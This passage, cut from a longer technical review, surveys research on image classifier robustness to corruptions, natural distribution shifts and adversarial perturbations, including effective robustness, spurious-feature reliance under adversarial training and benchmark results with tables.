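On CIFAR-10, RAAT had 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for ordinary PGD training. Both improvements are small, and clean accuracy is still more than ten points below what a ResNet-18 usually reaches without adversarial training. The best earlier method in the same comparison scored 0.3 points lower than RAAT on clean accuracy and 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 with a wider network, that method's clean accuracy was almost a point higher than RAAT's.

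EntProp does nearly the opposite, perturbing the pictures the network is most uncertain about, many of which probably lie near the decision boundary. The results don't necessarily conflict, because EntProp uses separate normalisation layers and Enomoto judged it mainly by accuracy on corrupted pictures, while Wang, Ye and colleagues measured resistance to attack. Their experiment still gives a reason to doubt that pictures near the boundary are always the most useful to perturb strongly.

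### Robustness that appears early and then fades

A network's robustness can also change during training. Researchers already knew that adversarial accuracy can peak and then decline as adversarial training continues. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, report something similar for common corruptions during ordinary training. They compared the signals that clean and corrupted copies of the same images produce at different depths of a ResNet-18. In the first layers, the signals were most alike early in training and became less alike later. Deeper layers showed no steady decline in similarity.

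Two methods are meant to keep the first layers close to their state early in training. Early-phase stabilisation (EPS) stops updating those layers after a chosen epoch and trains the rest as usual. Asymmetric weight reversion (AWR) trains all the layers for a while, resets the first ones to an earlier state, and then updates those layers at a much lower learning rate. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with EPS and 43.1% with AWR.

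Clean accuracy usually fell when the team combined these methods with other training techniques on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, then mCE (lower is better) averaged over four sets of corrupted images.

| Combined with | Neither | EPS | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1 / 73.4 | 76.2 / 72.9 | 74.1 / 72.4 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4 / 74.9 | 74.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 73.0 |
| CutMix | 76.9 / 77.1 | 74.3 / 75.7 | 74.4 / 76.0 |
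| Label smoothing | 76.6 / 76.5 | 74.5 / 75.4 | 74.7 / 75.2 |
| Dropout | 76.3 / 77.6 | 73.9 / 75.7 | 74.0 / 76.6 |

Nine of the ten combinations lost between 1.9 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Only AugMix with EPS avoided a loss, and its gain on corrupted pictures was the smallest in the table. Six of the ten combinations did worse than the same training without EPS or AWR on one of the four test sets, which contains corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The gains therefore depend partly on which corruptions are in the test.

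On ImageNet-100, the methods reduced clean accuracy less. Across five architectures, clean accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.9 points, and the average mCE always fell. It fell most on a wide ResNet-50, from 88.0 to 76.5, while clean accuracy dropped by 0.3 points. Ordinary training evidently produces first layers that are needlessly sensitive to corruptions in at least some networks.

It is less clear that training first creates a robust state and then destroys it. Yang, Shi and colleagues tried freezing the first layers in EPS at different epochs, from 0 to 40, and found that earlier freezing gave slightly better robustness. At epoch 0, those layers still have their random starting weights. Limiting how much they can adapt to clean pictures may therefore be enough to improve robustness, which would also help explain why clean accuracy often falls.

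## Do the gains carry over to natural shifts and to pretrained models?

Most of the gains described so far are on synthetic corruptions, which researchers can apply to any test set. In natural shifts, the new pictures may come from another country or a different camera, or show a familiar object in an unusual place. The same training methods help on some natural shifts, mainly those that change textures and fine detail, but do little on others. Ordinary adversarial training can even make a network depend more on backgrounds.

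### Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, so a gain on shifted data may reflect only higher clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by testing 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. The networks included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet provides.

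Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a network's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the ordinary networks, after rescaling both accuracies with a logit function. The line gives the shifted accuracy β that they would expect at each level of clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

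$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A training method can raise ρ while making the network worse on both test sets. Relative robustness therefore compares a network $f'$ trained with the method to the same network $f$ trained without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose an ordinary network has 76% accuracy on clean pictures and 64% on shifted ones, and a robustness method lowers these to 65% and 55%. If ordinary networks with 65% clean accuracy typically get 51% on the shifted pictures, then ρ is +4 points and τ is −9. The new network does better on shifted pictures than is typical for its clean accuracy, but it makes more mistakes than the original network on both sets. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method needs positive values of both ρ and τ. Clean accuracy can fall even when both are positive, so it needs a separate check.

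Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and very well on ObjectNet (0.95). Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the line had trained on much more data, and they gained only one or two points. More data didn't always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. The robustness methods gave little or no improvement.

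Robustness to synthetic changes was also a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among networks not trained in the standard way, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but networks trained on those two corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on the natural test sets.

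A correlation with corruption robustness may be unusually hard to find on ImageNetV2, because clean accuracy already explains nearly all the differences between ordinary networks there. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also cites an estimate that correcting for biases in how researchers built ImageNetV2 would shrink its accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6. Still, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts.

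Adversarial training did have an effect on video, in a test where a network must classify a chosen frame and its neighbours correctly and is scored on the frame it classifies worst. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this natural shift is closer than most to the small changes that adversarial training covers. But the training lowered clean accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate than the ordinary one on the two collections, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points.

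### Renditions, real blur and French storefronts

Augmentation does better when the natural shift changes texture. *The Many Faces of Robustness* compares several methods on ImageNet-R, whose paintings, toys and embroidery keep an object's shape but change its texture. The table gives percent accuracy, and every row except the last is for a ResNet-50. "Clean" refers to ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes.

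| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 36.1 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 74.9 | 31.4 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 |
| Stylised pictures | 91.1 | 41.5 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Clean accuracy can't explain this gain, and Taori and colleagues reach the same conclusion, measuring the network's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points. This result is compatible with their broader finding that most robustness methods fail on most natural shifts, because renditions are an exception.

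Adversarial training has mixed results on ImageNet-R. It lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the table by 4.7 points. But Taori and colleagues tested another adversarially trained network, with extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals, and it scored 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. The vision transformer that Rebuffi and colleagues trained only on adversarial images also gained almost eight points on ImageNet-R, despite losing nearly six on clean images. One likely reason for such gains is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine texture, which the renditions in ImageNet-R replace. Whether this outweighs the loss of clean accuracy seems to depend on the size of that loss, which was 17 points for the ResNet-50.

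*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that augmentations that improve accuracy on synthetic corruptions also improve it on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. Gains on synthetic tests can therefore carry over to real data, although real blur is about as close to a synthetic corruption as a natural shift can be.

No method helped much with a change of country. The same researchers tested this with pictures of shopfronts from Google StreetView, which networks had to sort into 20 types of business. The training pictures were all taken in 2019 with a newer camera in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Separate test sets changed one of these conditions at a time. Error rates changed little on pictures from earlier years or an older camera, but they roughly doubled on pictures from France, whichever augmentation was used. French shopfronts have a different architecture and design, which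 blending, recolouring or distorting North American ones doesn't reproduce.

The strength of a shift can matter as well as its type. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures in which a disturbance such as snow gradually increases. Their ranking can change with the severity of the disturbance. An average over severities may therefore favour a method that does worse at the severity a developer expects.

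### Why adversarial training can lower or raise ImageNet-A accuracy

In the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on that dataset. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on it by seven points, but the two experiments used very different networks and training data.

| Training | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
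| Ordinary | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 1.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 2.3 |
| AugMix | 3.8 |
| MixUp | 6.6 |
| CutMix | 7.3 |
| Pretraining on a dataset about ten times larger | 11.4 |

The drop from adversarial training is about 37 images out of 7,500. The ordinary network was already close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. EntProp's 3.3% also looks less impressive compared with the 2.2% from ordinary retraining.

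Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A stays near chance for networks with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50. Above that level, each further point of clean accuracy goes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 would normally fall below that level and an EfficientNet-B7 above it.

AdvProp raised the B7's clean accuracy by 0.7 points, which under this trend would correspond to a gain of at least 5.6 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the seven-point gain on ImageNet-A could therefore come with the gain in clean accuracy. The trend is only a rough guide, since it uses clean accuracy on 200 classes, while the 0.7 points were measured on 1,000 classes. Mixed training with shared normalisation layers raised the B7's clean accuracy almost as much, but raised its ImageNet-A accuracy less than half as much.

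A comparison within one architecture is more informative. Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 lost more than half of its ImageNet-A accuracy when trained only on adversarial images, but gained about ten points when trained on clean images too, with a separate token for each kind. The published results can therefore conflict even without a difference in architecture. Whether adversarial samples help or hurt on ImageNet-A can depend on whether training preserves clean accuracy.

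Training on ImageNet-A itself did not make a ResNet-50 accurate on it. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 80% of the set, and it classified less than 2% of the remaining pictures correctly. The experiment used only about 30 pictures per class, but it suggests that training a network on pictures it has misclassified, or similar ones, may not teach it to handle new hard pictures.

### How adversarial training can favour misleading cues

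Networks misclassify some ImageNet-A images because they rely on an object's surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Such cues are called spurious features because they often accompany a class in the training data but don't determine the correct label. Core features are the ones that determine it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features.

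The analysis starts with linear regression, where the output is $Y=X^\top\theta^\star+W$. Here $X$ is a vector of Gaussian features, $W$ is random noise and $\theta^\star$ has non-zero weights only on the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds $\theta^\star$ and ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training minimises $L(\theta)$, the average squared error after the worst change $\delta$ to $X$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$.

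An attacker with this budget can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and will move it in whichever direction increases the error. The squared error therefore becomes

$$\big(|Y-X^\top\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

The prediction error before the attack is Gaussian. If its standard deviation is $\sigma_\theta$, its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, and expanding the square gives

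$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 .$$

The model can lower this loss by predicting more accurately or by reducing $\|\theta\|_q$, and spurious features can help it reduce $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose there is one core feature $x_1$ with variance 1, $Y=x_1$, and a spurious feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then both predict perfectly, but an attacker can move their predictions by different amounts. The table gives that amount per unit of ε. The last column gives the mean squared error on new data where $x_2$ still has variance 1 but is unrelated to $x_1$.

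| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, spreading the weight over both features makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If $x_2=3x_1$, the weights (0, 1/3) also predict perfectly, and an ℓ∞ attack moves the prediction by only ε/3. Adversarial training then favors putting all the weight on the spurious feature.

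Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks put more weight on the spurious features. Training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they disrupted the correlations in the test data, performance consistently dropped more for a model that used all the features than for a model restricted to the core features.

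Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has limits. It requires core and spurious features to be separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for an object and its background but not for an object's misleading colour. It also describes the objective of adversarial training with unlimited data. In this model, ordinary training ignores spurious features completely, while real networks use backgrounds even without adversarial training. The theorem therefore gives a reason why adversarial training would increase reliance on spurious features, but it can't predict by how much.

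This argument fits the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training removes features that an attacker can easily reverse. The trained model may still rely on a background because it differs too much between classes for a small perturbation to disguise.

### Tests with backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s each trained at five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ radii. They repeated the tests on a wide ResNet-50.

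| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | 59.6 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 52.5 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 60.8 |

Even at the smallest ℓ∞ radius, half a step on the 0–255 pixel scale, clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points on the ResNet-18, 2.1 on the ResNet-50 and 1.2 on the wide ResNet-50. The larger networks lost less, as in the AdvProp experiments. Kireev and colleagues had found losses of at most 0.3 points on ImageNet-100 at the radii they selected, but this evidently doesn't guarantee an equally small loss on the full thousand classes.

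Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy across these networks, so there was no sign of the large gains in corruption robustness that adversarial training had produced on CIFAR-10. The test covered noise, blur and digital distortions, but not weather corruptions such as fog, where adversarial training tends to do worst.

On ObjectNet, accuracy fell by more than it would have in proportion to clean accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, because ObjectNet's photographs break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, while corruptions distort both but preserve the link. But proportions are a weak control for clean accuracy. If every network lost 30 points on ObjectNet, one with 76% clean accuracy would keep 61% of that accuracy, while one with 56% would keep only 46%. The trend line that Taori and colleagues use would be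 a fairer comparison.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds gives more direct evidence. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and has two versions with swapped backgrounds, one taking the new background from another picture of the same class and the other from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network relies on the usual link between background and class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5, the gap was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

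Waterbirds is a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new final layer on these images. When the background no longer matched the bird, all ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations lost more accuracy than their normally trained counterparts, as did six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations.

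Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much each reduced accuracy. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object when there were ten broad classes, but only ℓ2 training did with all thousand ImageNet classes. They suggest that with a thousand classes, a smaller change can make one background resemble another, so background cues have a smaller effective scale. This would fit their theory for ℓ∞ attacks, but they didn't measure the scale. The theory also doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds in the wide ResNet-50.

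The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 training at large radii and weak for ℓ∞ training. The background gaps grew almost steadily with the radius, so training at a small radius probably has a smaller effect. These results all come from ordinary adversarial training and may not apply to methods such as AdvProp that also train on clean images.

A spurious feature can also help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green, depending mostly on their class, and used ordinary training. When the tint matched the class more reliably, accuracy under attack was higher on test pictures tinted the same way, and it rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual attack radius of 8/255, so a typical attack could not have removed it. A network that resists attacks may therefore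 not be using the features a person would use.

### Attack resistance on shifted pictures

Some developers need a network that resists adversarial attacks on images from a shifted distribution. High accuracy on attacked images alone or shifted images alone is not enough. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all built to resist attacks, under 23 distribution shifts. These were 15 common corruptions and eight natural shifts, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also tested the networks against six kinds of attack not used in their training.

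For most shifts, a network's clean accuracy on unshifted images predicted its clean accuracy on shifted images, and the same was true of adversarial accuracy, with $R^2$ above 0.9 for both. The correlation was much weaker for ImageNet-A, CIFAR-10-R (a counterpart of ImageNet-R), noise, fog and contrast. It weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the less capable networks, so the trend is least reliable for the networks developers would most want to use.

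Adversarial accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on shifted images on CIFAR-10, and only a weak one on ImageNet. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks as an example. Figures are percent accuracy, and "shifted" weights natural shifts and corruptions equally.

| Network | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
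| Most attack-resistant network, WRN-70-16 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Training on colour attacks, ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Kireev and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Kireev and colleagues designed their network for common corruptions. It has the highest accuracy of these networks on both clean and shifted images, but almost no resistance to adversarial attack. Its shifted accuracy is 4.0 points above the benchmark's trend, so its higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain how well it does on shifted images. A developer who chose among these networks by adversarial accuracy would have rejected the one that performs best on shifted images when there is no attack.

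Adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 to 27 points under dataset shifts, depending on the training dataset and norm. Li and colleagues report that the most resistant networks lose the most, and they infer diminishing returns. In their CIFAR-10 table, averaged over image shifts and new attacks, the most resistant network's adversarial accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and the least resistant network's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. The most resistant network lost more percentage points, but both lost a little over two fifths of their adversarial accuracy.

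They also extended the trend lines to a hypothetical network that resists every attack on ordinary test images. On ImageNet, such a network would have only 43% adversarial accuracy on shifted images. The line for fog is almost flat, so ten more points of adversarial accuracy on ordinary images correspond to only about one more point on foggy ones. Extrapolating this far beyond existing networks is uncertain, but the flat line is consistent with the poor results of adversarial training on fog even without an attack.

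### Pretrained models

Developers now often start from a network pretrained on a large dataset, and the contents of that dataset affect which shifts the network can handle. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times more labelled data raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, but its ImageNet-R accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.2%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures can help more on ImageNet-R, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* points out that Instagram contains renditions, whereas ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude them. A pretrained network that does well on a test of distribution shift may therefore have already trained on similar pictures.

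Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether a little fine-tuning makes a pretrained vision transformer more robust. Despite the title, they used Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise rather than worst-case perturbations. Their model was a ViT-B/16 trained on a 21,000-class version of ImageNet and then on the usual thousand classes. They fine-tuned it for up to ten epochs on 10,000 images, with the blur or noise at one of three strengths, and then tested it on 1,000 new images.

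Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 72.5% at the mildest strength, 74.4% at the middle one and 75.3% at the strongest. Noise followed the same pattern. Fine-tuning on one corruption did little to improve accuracy on the other. Accuracy on unmodified pictures hardly changed. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard error of an accuracy around 75% is 1.4 points, so the test could miss a drop in clean accuracy as large as some of those in the ImageNet experiments above.

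The lack of transfer contrasts with Rusak and colleagues' finding that noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on non-noise corruptions by almost five points. They used the full ImageNet training set and kept half of each batch clean, while Gao and colleagues had about ten pictures per class. The studies also used different architectures. Rusak and colleagues' figure is an average over all non-noise corruptions, which could rise without a gain on Gaussian blur. The 2026 result is good evidence that brief fine-tuning on one distortion doesn't bring general robustness, but it doesn't show that longer noise training would fail on a transformer.

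Gao and colleagues also applied the network's final classifier to the output of each layer to see what had changed inside it. On distorted pictures, the correct class appeared in earlier layers after fine-tuning. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the signals near the end of the transformer into a larger set of simpler features. Fine-tuning hardly changed how similar these features were for a picture and its distorted copy. This suggests that the network learned to use existing features better rather than developing new ones that ignore the distortion. However, the test doesn't rule out new features, because the overall similarity could stay the same if some features improved and others worsened.

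Adversarial samples can bring larger gains when a small network learns from a pretrained model. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, they improved accuracy on natural shifts but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The small network can learn more from the larger model's predictions for the altered images than from the original labels.

### Text

Work on text also finds that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues cite experiments by Belinkov and Bisk on changes to single words, where robustness transferred only to a limited extent between artificial and naturally occurring substitutions.

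Clean accuracy seems to predict robustness less reliably for text than for ImageNet images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites earlier work in which language models were moderately robust to many natural shifts, but their clean accuracy did not straightforwardly predict their accuracy on shifted data. A training method for text could therefore improve robustness without improving clean accuracy, and a gain in clean accuracy would be weaker evidence of robustness than it is for most image shifts.
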